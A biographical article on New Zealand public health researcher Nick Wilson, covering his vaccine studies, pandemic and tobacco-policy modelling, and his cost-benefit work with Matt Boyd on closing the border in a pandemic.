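# The career of Nick Wilson, public health physician and catastrophic-risk researcher

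## Medical training and early research, 1997 to 2009

Nick Wilson is a New Zealand public health physician and a research professor of public health at the University of Otago in Wellington. The university also lists him as co-director of the Public Health Communication Centre and editor-in-chief of *The Briefing*, the centre's series of short research commentaries. Most of his several hundred papers are about smoking, diet, vaccines, infections and the cost of preventing illness. Since 2017 he has also written about global disasters, mostly with the philosopher and health researcher Matt Boyd, and he now describes his research focus as resilience to catastrophic risks, particularly severe pandemics and nuclear war. His career is of interest mainly because he came to that subject from work on tobacco taxes and immunisation surveys, and applied methods built for counting common deaths to events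 with few or no precedents.

Those methods belong to epidemiology, the study of how disease, injury and their causes vary across populations. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely damage human wellbeing worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of a flourishing civilisation. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people and the world recovered, so it was a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

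Wilson holds an MB ChB (the bachelor's degrees in medicine and surgery with which New Zealand doctors qualify), a Master of Public Health, and a DIH, usually short for Diploma in Industrial Health. An older University of Otago profile also lists FAFPHM, a fellowship of the Australasian Faculty of Public Health Medicine, which trains and certifies specialists in the field. Public health physicians are doctors who specialise in the health of populations instead of treating individual patients. They may trace an outbreak, plan a vaccination programme or advise a government on a tax. According to the older profile, Wilson was a doctor, then a public health physician, then a university researcher, but the profile gives no years for the degrees or the first posts.

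The University's list of Wilson's publications begins in 1997 with an article on travel vaccination, written with Michael Baker, an epidemiologist who was still his co-author in 2026. In 2000 Wilson contributed chapters on education, occupational class and employment to a Ministry of Health book on social inequalities in health. By the mid-2000s he was working in the Department of Public Health at Otago's Wellington medical school, where he published more on tobacco than on any other subject. He and Baker were also pressing the government to regulate chicken meat as the main source of the country's *Campylobacter* food poisoning.

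### Vaccine studies in the Pacific

Some of his earliest research tested whether vaccination programmes in poorer countries were working. The hepatitis B virus can persist in the body for life and lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer, and babies can catch it from their mothers. In 1995 a regional project began supplying vaccine to ten Pacific island countries. In *The effectiveness of the infant hepatitis B immunisation program*, Wilson, Ruff and colleagues (2000) examined how well the project was preventing chronic infection in Fiji, Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu. They compared the proportion of pre-school children who had the virus's surface antigen in their blood, a protein that marks a current infection, with the proportion in a historical control group of students.

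The children were 0.19 times as likely as the students to test positive, with an uncertainty range of 0.12 to 0.31. The programme's effectiveness against chronic carriage was therefore 81% (one minus 0.19). Fiji had the lowest relative risk, 0.10, and Tonga the highest, 0.34.

The vaccination schedules that Wilson and colleagues tabulated explain much of why only 22% of children in Fiji had received all three doses by the age of six months, against 84% in Vanuatu. Until 1997 Fiji gave the third dose at eight months and Vanuatu gave it at ten weeks, so a Fijian baby could be on schedule and still count as incomplete at six months. A historical comparison cannot separate the vaccine's effect from that of other changes over the same period, and students have had more years in which to catch the virus. But the difference was fivefold overall, with a large drop in each of the four countries, so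 other factors are unlikely to explain much of it.

The next studies were on *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, or Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia in small children but, despite its name, does not cause influenza. In *Estimating the Haemophilus influenzae type b (Hib) disease burden* (2003), Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues estimated how much illness it had caused among Fijian children under five. They made one estimate with a World Health Organization rapid assessment tool and another from the fall in disease after Fiji introduced the vaccine, so that each could be checked against the other. In *High incidence of Haemophilus influenzae type b infection in children* (2003), Russell, Carapetis and colleagues, including Wilson, applied the same tool in four Pacific countries alongside counts of laboratory-confirmed cases. A companion paper, *Haemophilus influenzae type b infection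 in children in Pacific countries* (2004), put the yearly incidence of Hib meningitis in three of the countries at 70 to 84 per 100,000 children under five, and the cost of vaccination at US$1,000 to US$10,000 for each death prevented.

### Bioterrorism and pandemic influenza

Wilson began publishing on large-scale threats in 2002, the year after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States. His publications that year included a letter reporting that the attacks had reduced calls to New Zealand's Quitline, a telephone service for smokers who want to stop. They also included a research article with Douglas Lush in the *New Zealand Medical Journal*, "Bioterrorism in the Northern Hemisphere and potential impact on New Zealand". The title refers to the effects of a distant disaster on a remote island country, which Wilson and Boyd would later study in the case of nuclear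 war.

In 2005 Wilson published three estimates of the effects of the next influenza pandemic, all made with FluAid, a free program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The user enters the population of each age group and the share of each group with a condition, such as diabetes, that makes influenza more dangerous. The user also chooses an incidence rate, the proportion of people who fall ill in the first wave. FluAid applies fixed rates of death, hospital admission and medical consultation to each group and adds up the results. It does not spread the cases over time, so Wilson and his co-authors did that separately, assuming an eight-week wave with 32.3% of all cases in the fourth week, a pattern they took from a published simulation.

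Wilson, Mansoor and Baker estimated how the next influenza pandemic could affect New Zealanders' health in *Estimating the impact of the next influenza pandemic on population health* (2005). Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues did the same for 20 tropical Pacific countries and territories in *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (2005). Both papers used incidence rates of 15% and 35%.

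| First wave, at 15% and 35% incidence | New Zealand | 20 Pacific countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,600 to 3,700 | 650 to 1,530 |
| Hospital admissions | 6,900 to 16,200 | 3,540 to 8,250 |
| Medical consultations | 325,000 to 759,000 | 241,000 to 563,000 |
| Share of hospital beds needed in the peak week | 42% (at 35% incidence) | 15% to 34% |

The upper end of every range in the table is about 2.3 times the lower end, which is 35 divided by 15. The ranges therefore reflect uncertainty about how many people catch the virus, but not about how deadly it is. The death rates came mostly from North American data on the 1957 pandemic and on ordinary influenza since then. They yield 22 to 52 deaths per 100,000 people for the Pacific. Wilson and colleagues thought this range plausible because its lower end matched the American rate in 1957 and its upper end was well below the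 toll of 1918. The match with 1957 is weak support, since much of the model's data came from that pandemic.

The projections covered a smaller and a larger version of a pandemic like that of 1957, and the projected death rates were also far below those of 1918. New Zealand had about four million people in 2005, so an estimate of 3,700 deaths comes to roughly 90 per 100,000. In 1918, New Zealand lost 745 people per 100,000, and Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population.

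Each paper says that the true impact could be well above or below the estimate, and gives a more virulent strain as one possible reason. The impact could also have been lower than estimated, because the model left out quarantine, vaccines and antiviral drugs. The NZ Herald reported this uncertainty, and added that the Ministry of Health was stockpiling more than 800,000 doses of an antiviral, enough to treat a fifth of the population. Simmers (2005), in *Coming -- ready or not?*, a press release from the New Zealand Medical Association, led with the upper figures: up to 3,700 dead and nearly half of all hospital beds full.

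For the third estimate, in *The potential impact of the next influenza pandemic*, Wilson, Baker and colleagues (2005) applied FluAid to New Zealand's 3,074 general practitioners. They assumed that doctors are healthier than other people and halved the share at high risk, an adjustment they called arbitrary and made to err on the low side. Under these assumptions, the country would lose 1.2% to 2.7% of its general practice time in the worst week. A harsher scenario, with longer illnesses, a shorter and steeper wave and half a day per doctor spent caring for sick relatives, raised the loss to 9.3%. Neither scenario included doctors staying home for fear of infection, which Wilson and colleagues suspected could reduce capacity more than the disease itself. They offered the figures for planning against bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks.

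According to the Pacific paper, a pandemic on the modelled scale would be the worst internal demographic event since 1918 for many of the islands. On some islands, though, it would kill fewer people than malaria, diarrhoea and other infections, poor sanitation, poor diet and tobacco do in a typical year. This comparison is typical of Wilson in these years.

From 2006 to 2008, Wilson co-authored a mathematical model of pandemic influenza in an isolated region, a review of border controls in the pandemic plans of six South Pacific nations, and a report on the protective effect of maritime quarantine in the South Pacific in 1918 and 1919. A central question in his later work was whether an island can keep a pandemic out.

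### Terrorism and road crashes

In 2005, Wilson and his Otago colleague George Thomson wrote a group of papers to compare a feared cause of death with a familiar one. *Deaths from international terrorism compared with road crash deaths in OECD countries* compared terrorism deaths from 1994 to 2003, taken from a US State Department database, with road deaths in 2000 and 2001 in 29 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries. Road crashes killed people at about 390 times the rate of international terrorism. The ratio was lowest in the United States, at 142, where road crashes in 2001 still killed as many people every 26 days as the September 11 attacks did. Wilson and Thomson concluded that policymakers should know of the difference when they allocate money for prevention.

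The American figures imply that nearly all American deaths from international terrorism in that decade occurred on September 11, a point missing from the abstract. One September 11 toll every 26 days is about 14 a year and 140 in ten years, almost exactly the ratio of 142. An average based on one event depends heavily on whether the chosen years include it, and the next event could be larger.

In *Resources for terror and road injury prevention*, Richter and Berman (2006), of an injury prevention centre in Jerusalem, criticised the paper in the same journal. They objected that the count stopped before the bombings in Madrid (191 dead) and London (52 dead) and left out Israel, Beslan, Iraq and citizens of OECD countries killed abroad. Adding Madrid and London would have changed little, since 243 deaths are less than a tenth of the September 11 toll. The other omissions matter more to anyone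 who regards terrorism as one global problem, but Wilson and Thomson had asked only about deaths within OECD countries.

Richter and Berman's other arguments are harder to answer. They wrote that road safety does not lack money, because speed cameras in Britain and in the Australian state of Victoria had cut road deaths by 40% to 50% in a decade and paid for themselves. They also suggested that deaths from terrorism might be few because governments spend so much on preventing it. By the paper's logic, they argued, the Netherlands could neglect its dykes because it had had no recent floods.

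The critics overstated the paper's claim. In the abstract, Wilson and Thomson asked policymakers to be aware of the ratio, but did not say that it dictates a transfer of funds. The critics' point about the dykes is sound, however, because a death toll measures the harm that remains after prevention, while a spending decision should depend on what the next dollar would buy. Wilson and Thomson replied in a letter, "The logic of comparing international terrorism with other causes of injury". They also had to defend a related study in the *European Journal of Epidemiology* against a critic who called it incomplete. They had explained the purpose of the series in a third comparison, with smoking, *Policy lessons from comparing mortality from two global forces* (Thomson and Wilson, 2005): governments should know what else the money for counter-terrorism could have achieved, and how differences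 in the perception of risk shape policy. Wilson's views later became much closer to those of his critics, and he argued for preparing for disasters that appear in no recent mortality table.

The journal page that carried the attack also carried a letter on climate policy from Wilson and C. Wallace of Victoria University of Wellington. They proposed measures that would cut both emissions and injuries, such as lowering the temperature of household hot water, which saves energy and prevents scalds. They added that carbon charges could reduce Western dependence on Middle Eastern oil and therefore the risk of deaths from military action and terrorist attacks.

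### Nuclear weapons

Wilson's writing on nuclear weapons from this period is more advocacy and commentary than measurement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most of the world's states to forgo nuclear weapons, and the five it recognises as nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Its members meet every five years to review progress, and in 2005 they failed to agree on any substantive conclusions. Wilson, J. Loretz and J. Johnstone published "Lessons from the unsuccessful 2005 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference" that year in *Medicine, Conflict & Survival*, a journal on the health effects of war.

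Wilson also wrote several short letters around the time of that article. In 2004 he wrote to the *New Zealand Medical Journal* about the safety of nuclear-powered vessels, and in 2005 to the *British Medical Journal* about nuclear weapons as a "post-communist health hazard". In 2006 he and Osman Mansoor, his co-author on the influenza and Hib papers, praised New Zealand's nuclear-free law as the legacy of David Lange, the prime minister whose government passed it in 1987. An old ITC Project staff profile, *Nick Wilson*, lists "disarmament and peace and conflict studies" among his interests, alongside tobacco and infectious disease. None of his institutional profiles mentions an office in a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, so the evidence for his part in that cause is his published work. He did not quantify the consequences of a nuclear war for New Zealand until the 2020s.

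## Tobacco control and the modelling of health policy, 1999 to 2025

Wilson's main partner in tobacco research was George Thomson, his co-author on the terrorism papers. They began with the history of tobacco control in New Zealand, publishing an article in 1999 on the years 1945 to 1961 and another in 2000 on the 1990s, when ministers signalled to health officials that tobacco was not a priority. They then turned to tobacco tax.

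### Tobacco tax and poor households

A tobacco tax leads some people to quit but takes money from those who keep smoking, many of whom are poor. In *Tobacco spending and children in low income households* (2002), Thomson, Wilson and colleagues used census figures, household spending surveys and Customs data to examine the hardship that tobacco causes in families with children. Tobacco spending reduced the money available for basic necessities by 14% in some low-income households, according to a Scoop (2005) report on Thomson and Wilson's work.

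Financial hardship can shorten lives, so a tobacco tax might cancel some of its own health benefit. Wilson, Thomson and colleagues (2004) estimated the size of this loss in *How much downside?* People in deprived neighbourhoods die younger, but nobody knew how much of the difference was due to lack of money. They therefore made three estimates, attributing 100%, 50% or 25% of it to financial hardship, and considered 25% the most likely. They combined that share with survey data on tobacco spending to estimate how much hardship from the tax reduces life expectancy. The 100% estimate is best read as an upper limit, since people in deprived neighbourhoods also smoke more. Blakely, Cobiac and colleagues (2015) noted in *Health, Health Inequality, and Cost Impacts of Annual Increases in Tobacco Tax* that New Zealand modelling suggests the harm from tax-related hardship is small compared with the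 harm from smoking.

Even a small average loss can be unfair, because some smokers pay the tax while others gain from quitting. Wilson and Thomson argued in 2005 that the tax would be more ethical if the government spent the revenue on helping people quit. The Smokefree Coalition, a campaign group, asked for a tenth of the $900 million collected, according to Scoop's *Tied Tobacco Tax Needed To Fund Quitting*. The government was then spending about $30 million a year on tobacco control, or roughly 3% of the revenue.

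The New Zealand Ministry of Health commissioned Wilson to review the evidence in 2003 and then to write a plan, which it published as *Clearing the Smoke* (2004). The aim was to cut smoking from 25% of the population to 20% by 2009 through taxation, smokefree workplaces, advertising campaigns and cheaper help with quitting. Nicola Boyes reported in the NZ Herald that British American Tobacco responded to the plan by calling smoking an adult choice, and that the director of the anti-smoking group ASH said it contained much of the same old approach and no new money.

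Wilson was later a principal investigator of the New Zealand arm of the International Tobacco Control (ITC) Project, which surveys smokers in many countries to learn how they respond to policies. He also co-directed BODE3, Otago's Burden of Disease Epidemiology, Equity and Cost-Effectiveness programme, which built computer models to compare ways of preventing illness.

### How a BODE3 model works

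BODE3's researchers measured health in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year lived in full health, and a year with an illness that reduces a person's health by a fifth counts as 0.8. The unit puts longer life and better health on one scale. Wilson and Boyd later used it to estimate the value of closing the border in a pandemic.

The tax study by Blakely and colleagues, with Wilson as last author, is a good example of the method. The team grouped the 4.4 million people living in New Zealand in 2011 by age, sex and ethnicity (Māori, the country's Indigenous people, and non-Māori). They used a life table, a year-by-year calculation of survival, to age each group and subtract the expected deaths until nobody was left. They ran 16 smaller life tables in parallel for diseases linked to smoking, such as stroke and lung cancer. People enter a disease table when they fall ill and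 leave it when they recover or die.

The team then simulated these lifetimes twice. In the first, called business as usual, smoking followed the trends between the 2006 and 2013 censuses, with the effect of tax rises removed. In the second, tobacco tax rose by 10% a year from 2011 to 2031. Each rise cut the number of smokers by 3.8% among people aged 15 to 20 but by 1.0% among those aged 35 or more, because young people respond more to price. The team assumed the effect was a fifth larger for Māori.

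The next step converts a fall in smoking into a fall in disease. If 20% of a group smoke and smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as other people, the group's average risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 times that of a non-smoker. If a policy reduces smoking to 15%, the average risk drops to 2.35, and new cases fall by (2.8 − 2.35) / 2.8, or 16%. Epidemiologists call this percentage the population impact fraction. In the full calculation, the extra risk of people who quit fades over 20 years instead of vanishing at once.

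Fewer new cases mean less illness, fewer deaths and lower treatment costs. The health gain is the number of QALYs in the second simulation minus those in the first. The team took costs from people's linked records of publicly funded care, and included the later health care of those who live longer because they quit. They repeated the analysis 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, to see how much the results varied.

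The tax rises gained 260,000 QALYs (95% uncertainty range 155,000 to 419,000), or about three weeks of full health per person, and saved the health system NZ$3.77 billion. The yearly gain took about 50 years to peak, because the tax mostly affects young people who would not have fallen ill for decades. Economists often discount such distant benefits. At 3% a year, a QALY gained in 50 years counts as 0.23 of one gained today, and the total falls to 60,400. That is far below the uncertainty range, so the choice of discount rate affects the result more than all the uncertainty the team included in the model.

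Māori made up 15% of the population and received 40% of the gain. That figure understates the benefit in one respect. Māori die younger from other causes, so preventing a Māori death from lung cancer adds fewer years to the total. When the team recalculated with non-Māori rates of death and illness, the Māori gain rose from 105,000 to 156,000 QALYs. But by 2041 the tax would narrow the gap in death rates between Māori and non-Māori aged 45 and over by only 2.3%.

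### Five endgame strategies

In 2011 the government adopted the goal of a smokefree country by 2025, commonly taken to mean a smoking rate below 5% among both Māori and non-Māori. In 2018 Wilson and his BODE3 colleagues compared five tobacco endgame strategies, which are meant to bring smoking close to zero instead of reducing it gradually. Their comparison started each strategy in 2011, when 34.7% of Māori and 14.1% of non-Māori smoked.

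| Strategy | Māori smoking in 2025 | Non-Māori smoking in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Cutting tobacco outlets from 5,979 to 18 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Raising tobacco tax by 10% a year | 16.0% | 6.8% |
| Tobacco-free generation: no sales to anyone born from 1993 | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Outlet cuts, tax rises and tobacco-free generation together | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| "Sinking lid": shrinking the legal supply to nothing by 2025 | about 0% | about 0% |

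Only the sinking lid met the goal for both groups, and it did so by definition, because the researchers specified that legal sales would end in 2025. They assumed that smokers would absorb half of each cut in supply by quitting and half by smoking less. Under these assumptions, the sinking lid gained 282,000 QALYs, discounted at 3%, compared with 28,900 for closing outlets. It also produced its benefits sooner, delivering 18% of its eventual health gain by 2040. The tobacco-free generation had delivered only 6% by then, because a ban on sales to young people does not help middle-aged smokers.

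### The model behind the 2022 law

A majority Labour government took office in 2020, and within months the minister Ayesha Verrall proposed an action plan to end smoking, according to *Looking back and planning ahead*. The government commissioned Otago and University of Melbourne researchers to model the plan. Their results underpinned the regulatory impact statement that Cabinet considered in early 2022, as the modellers wrote in Down To Earth's *New policy settings to cut smoking prevalence to under 5%*.

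Ait Ouakrim, Wilson and colleagues (2023) reported the work in *Tobacco endgame intervention impacts on health gains and Māori:non-Māori health inequity*, which appeared in a 2024 issue of *Tobacco Control*. The Wilson in second place is Tim Wilson of Melbourne. Nick Wilson, another of the twelve authors, helped to lead the design of the modelling. The plan had three parts:

- Denicotinisation, or cutting the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to sustain addiction, such as 0.4 mg per cigarette.
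- A 95% cut in the number of shops selling tobacco.
- A smokefree generation: a permanent ban on selling tobacco to anyone born after 2005.

The researchers added vaping to the BODE3 method. They sorted people into seven states, such as never having smoked, smoking, vaping after quitting, or both smoking and vaping, and set the yearly probability of moving between them. A panel of experts estimated that denicotinisation would cut smoking by about 85% within five years, compared with business as usual. To estimate how many smokers would quit if shops closed, the team averaged 16%, an estimate based on travel costs, and 23%, the share who said they would quit in the ITC survey in New Zealand.

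In the model, all three measures and a media campaign together cut smoking from 31.8% of Māori adults in 2022 to 7.3% in 2025, and from 11.8% to 2.7% of non-Māori adults. The package gained 594,000 health-adjusted life-years, which are close to BODE3's QALYs. Denicotinisation alone gained 566,000, closing shops 109,000 and the smokefree generation 75,500. These separate gains add up to more than the package's total because some of the same people would quit under more than one measure.

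By 2040 the gap in death rates between Māori and non-Māori aged 45 and over was projected to be about 23% smaller for women and nearly 10% smaller for men. For women, this was more than eight times the effect of the tax rises, which had narrowed the gap by 2.7%. Māori stood to gain more because more of them smoked, especially among women, and because they had higher rates of the diseases that smoking causes. Ait Ouakrim and colleagues thought it unlikely that any other feasible health measure would narrow the gap as much.

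### Uncertain inputs and illicit tobacco

No country had tried denicotinisation, so the largest number in the model came from expert judgement. The researchers also tested a lower estimate. If the measure cut smoking by 67% instead of 85%, the package still gained 545,000 health-adjusted life-years. This test was limited because the 67% came from the same panel's range. The US Food and Drug Administration had earlier put a similar question to its own experts, whose estimates of the effect on quitting averaged 77%, with one as low as 21%. The New Zealand team attributed their panel's greater optimism to strong border controls and easy access to vapes.

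The model's starting smoking rate is a larger problem. The team projected smoking from surveys up to 2019/20. They left out the next two years, when smoking fell sharply, because the pandemic or expectation of the new law might have distorted the figures. Their model therefore began with 31.8% of Māori smoking in 2022, while the national survey found 19.9% in 2021/22. The survey included people aged 15 to 19 and the model did not, but that group is too small to explain the difference. The researchers acknowledged that they had overestimated the gains if the recent fall was not an effect of the coming law. Because denicotinisation leads a share of existing smokers to quit, the overestimate would be roughly proportional to the excess in the starting rate.

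Another objection was that a mostly non-Māori government would be imposing the measures on Māori. The researchers answered that Māori leaders had proposed an endgame aimed at the industry rather than at smokers in the mid-2000s, and that a Māori governance group had helped shape the plan.

Critics of strict tobacco laws also warn that smokers will turn to the black market. The team did not model illicit trade explicitly. They argued that New Zealand has strong customs controls, no land borders and a poor climate for growing tobacco, and that the gains would be only modestly smaller if smoking levelled off at 1% to 3% instead of zero. In the 2018 study, a rise in the illicit share of the market to as much as 15% had made little difference.

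Wilson and others also looked for evidence of cigarette smuggling by surveying littered packs while the border was closed to tourists, according to the University of Otago publication list. The closure made it less likely that visitors had dropped any foreign packs found. But a litter survey can measure smuggling only under the laws in force at the time. It cannot show how many smokers would look for illegal cigarettes once the legal ones had almost no nicotine.

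### Repeal and the latest figures

Parliament passed the three measures in December 2022. A National-led coalition took office after the 2023 election and repealed them in February 2024, before any had taken effect. Wilson publicly opposed the repeal. He co-authored a commentary, "The smokefree legislation is evidence-based, removing it is not", and an economic study that projected large gains for citizens, and both lower health costs and lost tobacco tax for the government. Later in 2024 the government launched its own plan, built on existing measures such as help with quitting (*Patterns of smoking by age and ethnicity*, 2026).

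Daily smoking then stayed at 6.8% to 6.9% from 2022/23 to 2024/25, according to *Smoking prevalence and trends* (Nip, Edwards and colleagues, 2025). The head of the Māori public health organisation Hāpai Te Hauora blamed the repeal for the lack of progress in *Māori smoking rates stall for the first time in over a decade* (Te Ao Māori News, 2025). The repeal may have prevented a later fall, but it cannot explain how the stall began, because most of the 2023/24 survey year had passed before Parliament voted.

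In 2025/26, 5.9% of people aged 15 and over smoked daily, about 259,000 people, down from 6.7% a year earlier, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Smoking and vaping* (2026). The rate was 13.9% for Māori, 12.5% for Pacific peoples, 5.1% for European and other New Zealanders and 2.8% for Asian New Zealanders. The country missed its 2025 goal narrowly overall and by a wide margin for Māori. Even without the law, Māori smoking fell to about half the 28.7% that Ait Ouakrim and colleagues had projected for 2025 under business as usual. Vaping is a likely reason, since 11.2% of adults vape daily and just over half of them are former smokers.

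Recent figures also weaken the argument that an island's borders will keep illicit tobacco out. Legal tobacco sales fell by more than 20% in 2025, and the associate health minister, Casey Costello, said that illegal cigarettes were probably part of the reason (quoted in Farrar, 2026, *Legal tobacco sales fall*). The smoking rate fell by only about 12% between the last two surveys. Smokers may also be smoking less, so the difference between the two falls does not measure smuggling.

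### Linear programming and bread

Wilson's interest in cheap prevention extended to food. He had written letters supporting taxes on fat and salt, and BODE3's modelling suggested that reducing salt in processed food would bring larger health gains than the tobacco tax rises. In 2016 he used linear programming to design breads that would be cheap and good for the heart.

Linear programming is a mathematical method for finding the best mix of ingredients, or of anything else, within fixed limits. The user chooses a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the cost of a loaf, and sets limits on other totals, such as a maximum for salt and a minimum for fibre. The cost and the other totals must be linear, which means that doubling the amount of an ingredient doubles what it adds to each total.

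In an invented example, a mixture of flour and seeds must have at least 70 g of fibre per kilogram. Flour costs $1 a kilogram and contains 30 g of fibre, while seeds cost $5 and contain 230 g. If seeds make up a share *s* of the mixture, the limit is 30(1 − *s*) + 230*s* ≥ 70, so *s* must be at least 0.2. Because seeds cost more than flour, the cheapest mixture contains exactly 20% seeds and costs $1.80 a kilogram. The answer lies at the limit, as it generally does in linear programming, and a computer can solve problems with dozens of ingredients by moving from one corner of the permitted range to the next. The method also gives the cost of tightening each limit. In this example, every extra 10 g of fibre required per kilogram adds 20 cents.

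A mathematically optimal recipe can still make bad bread, because dough with too many seeds may not rise and nutrient totals do not measure taste. The user has to add requirements like these as further limits. Wilson used the technique again in 2023 to work out which frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand in a nuclear winter.

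## The first work with Matt Boyd on pandemics, future lives and AI, 2016 to early 2020

Matt Boyd has a doctorate in philosophy and owns Adapt Research, a New Zealand company through which he studies health, technology and catastrophic risk. His joint publications with Wilson begin in 2016 with a study of soldiers who survived an outbreak of the 1918 influenza on the *Tahiti*, a crowded troopship taking New Zealanders to the First World War. The outbreak killed 77 of the 1,107 servicemen aboard. Wilson, Boyd and their colleagues used military files to find out how long the survivors lived, and compared them with men from the troopships that sailed just before and just after. The *Tahiti* survivors lived to 71.5 on average and the comparison group to 71.0, so the outbreak had no visible effect on the survivors' lifespans. It may have killed the frailest men, which would hide some lasting harm.

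This was conventional epidemiology, but within a year the two men were modelling hypothetical pandemics. In *The Scholar of Doom*, a 2021 interview in *North & South* magazine, Boyd called his approach utilitarian and said he wants the greatest benefit for the greatest number of people, including future generations. This approach fits well with Wilson's habit of adding up QALYs.

### Closing the border

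The World Health Organization advised that closing a border in a pandemic would cost a great deal and was unlikely to keep the disease out. Wilson had some evidence that islands could be an exception. Four of the 11 South Pacific jurisdictions in his earlier study of 1918 and 1919 used strict border controls and delayed the virus by 3 to 30 months, according to the 2020 review *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*. But *Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009), a modelling study he had conceived with Baker, concluded that few island nations could keep influenza out by restricting travel alone.

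Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, asked how severe a pandemic would have to be for New Zealand to gain from a complete closure. Wilson was the last of the five authors. They built a spreadsheet with two scenarios:

- In Scenario A, the virus infects 40% of the population, puts 2.75% in hospital and kills 0.275%, or 12,400 people.
- In Scenario B, it infects half the population and kills ten times as many, 124,000. Boyd and colleagues had in mind an agent, possibly engineered, that spreads like influenza and kills like Ebola.

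They described Scenario A as having half the death rate of 1918, because antibiotics and better nursing would save some patients. But they halved the 1918 rate for European New Zealanders, which was 550 per 100,000. The rate for the whole country, including Māori, was 745, so Scenario A is milder than its description suggests.

To put a dollar value on preventing deaths, the team valued a QALY at NZ$45,000, roughly the country's output per person. They calculated the most society should pay to save one life at each age, after subtracting the cost of the survivor's later health care. With future years discounted at 3%, the maximum was $1.288 million for a child under five, $994,000 for a person in their late thirties and $521,000 for a person aged 65 to 69.

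Scenario A costs the country $14.4 billion if the border stays open. About $2.5 billion of that pays for hospital care (124,000 admissions at $20,225 each), and nearly all the rest is the value of the lives lost. The main cost of closing the border is lost tourism. On an average day New Zealand had about 151,000 foreign visitors, who spent $125 each, so 26 weeks without them would cost $3.4 billion. Closing the border would therefore have a net benefit of $11.0 billion.

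This calculation assumes that the closure works and that trade continues, with ships' crews staying aboard and aircrews in isolation. The team also tested what happens when either assumption fails.

| Net benefit of closing the border (NZ$ billion) | Scenario A, 12 weeks | Scenario A, 26 weeks | Scenario B, 12 weeks | Scenario B, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure works and trade continues | 12.8 | 11.0 | 119.0 | 117.2 |
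| Closure fails but prevents 10% of cases and deaths | −1.9 | −3.7 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Closure works but trade falls by half | −5.6 | −21.2 | 100.6 | 85.0 |
| Closure works but trade stops | −23.2 | −52.5 | 82.9 | 53.7 |

Against a pandemic as deadly as Scenario B, closing the border is worthwhile in every row, even if it fails. In Scenario A, the answer depends on trade and on the chance of success, for which Boyd and colleagues gave no number. If tourism takes 26 weeks to recover, a successful 26-week closure gains $9.3 billion and a failed one loses $3.7 billion. These figures imply that closure is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is better than about 28%, provided that trade continues.

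The trade figures are rough. The team counted every dollar of lost imports and exports, nearly $2 billion a week, and added a three-month recovery. Boyd and colleagues noted that a country that cannot import cars keeps the money, and that its unsold timber keeps growing. But a country that runs out of imported fuel or medicine loses far more than the price of the goods. The team also overstated the cost of closure by including all the lost tourism, since few people would take a holiday abroad during a lethal pandemic anyway.

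The 2020 review concluded that complete closure was unfeasible even for isolated islands, because they need to import food and medical supplies. This objection does not apply to the main calculation, which assumes that cargo keeps arriving. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* (2022) is more relevant to whether a closure would work. It matched 47 complete closures by island countries with comparable cases and found no significant fall in new infections. But infections were already rising before those closures, whereas Boyd and colleagues modelled a country that shuts its border before the virus arrives. The result is therefore better evidence that governments close their borders too late, a danger the team had acknowledged, than that an early closure would fail.

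### The price of a life

Most of the benefit in the model comes from the value it places on life. When Boyd and colleagues counted only health-system savings against the costs of closure, a 12-week closure produced a net gain of $0.3 billion and a 26-week closure a net loss of $0.6 billion in both scenarios.

Their valuation was low compared with those used for other public spending. In April 2020 the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank supported by business leaders, reused the model in *Quantifying the wellbeing costs of COVID-19* (Wilkinson, 2020). Wilkinson pointed out that New Zealand's road engineers valued a life at about $4 million. At that value, closing the border for 12 weeks in Scenario A would gain roughly $15 billion instead of losing $23.2 billion, even if all trade stopped.

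Wilkinson kept the 2017 valuation but changed the ages of the people who died. The 1918 virus killed many children and young adults, and the average death in the model cost $951,000. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, which reduced the average to $363,000. On this basis, spending 6.1% of a year's national output could be justified if it was certain to prevent 33,600 deaths. Wilkinson did not endorse the model and listed several weaknesses, including that it left out the production lost when people fall ill or die.

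Boyd, Wilson and their colleagues had already dealt with that omission in a second study, published in 2018. They replaced their own spreadsheet with CBAx, the New Zealand Treasury's cost-benefit analysis tool, which counts the work, taxes, welfare payments and pensions of the people saved. CBAx also discounts the future at 6% a year instead of 3%, which more than halves the value of a life-year 30 years away.

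*Modelling the Potential Costs & Benefits of Protecting an Island Nation* (Wilson, Boyd and colleagues, 2017), a set of conference slides, reported the results in advance. Over 50 years, the net benefit of a successful 26-week closure fell to $7.9 billion in Scenario A and rose to $144 billion in Scenario B. Over five years, the closure in Scenario A loses $2.9 billion, so a government looking only one or two elections ahead would have a reason to leave the border open. The closure loses money over the shorter period because the tourism losses come at once, while the people saved live out their extra years gradually.

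The new method also made the case for closure in Scenario B less dependent on the dollar value assigned to a life. With no value placed on QALYs, closure still gained $40.8 billion over 50 years in Scenario B, but lost $2.6 billion in Scenario A. Closure in Scenario A was still good value by the usual standards of health spending, at $14,400 per QALY gained. The re-analysis still assumed that closure would succeed.

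In a 2017 summary on the website of what is now the Public Health Communication Centre, the team asked the government to prepare with legal powers to close the border to air travel within hours, plans endorsed by all the major parties, and simulation exercises. Wilson warned in his slides that the Epidemic Preparedness Act relied on a list of named diseases and might not cover a new pathogen. He and his colleagues also wanted laws to protect politicians from being sued over a closure and to compensate the tourism industry.

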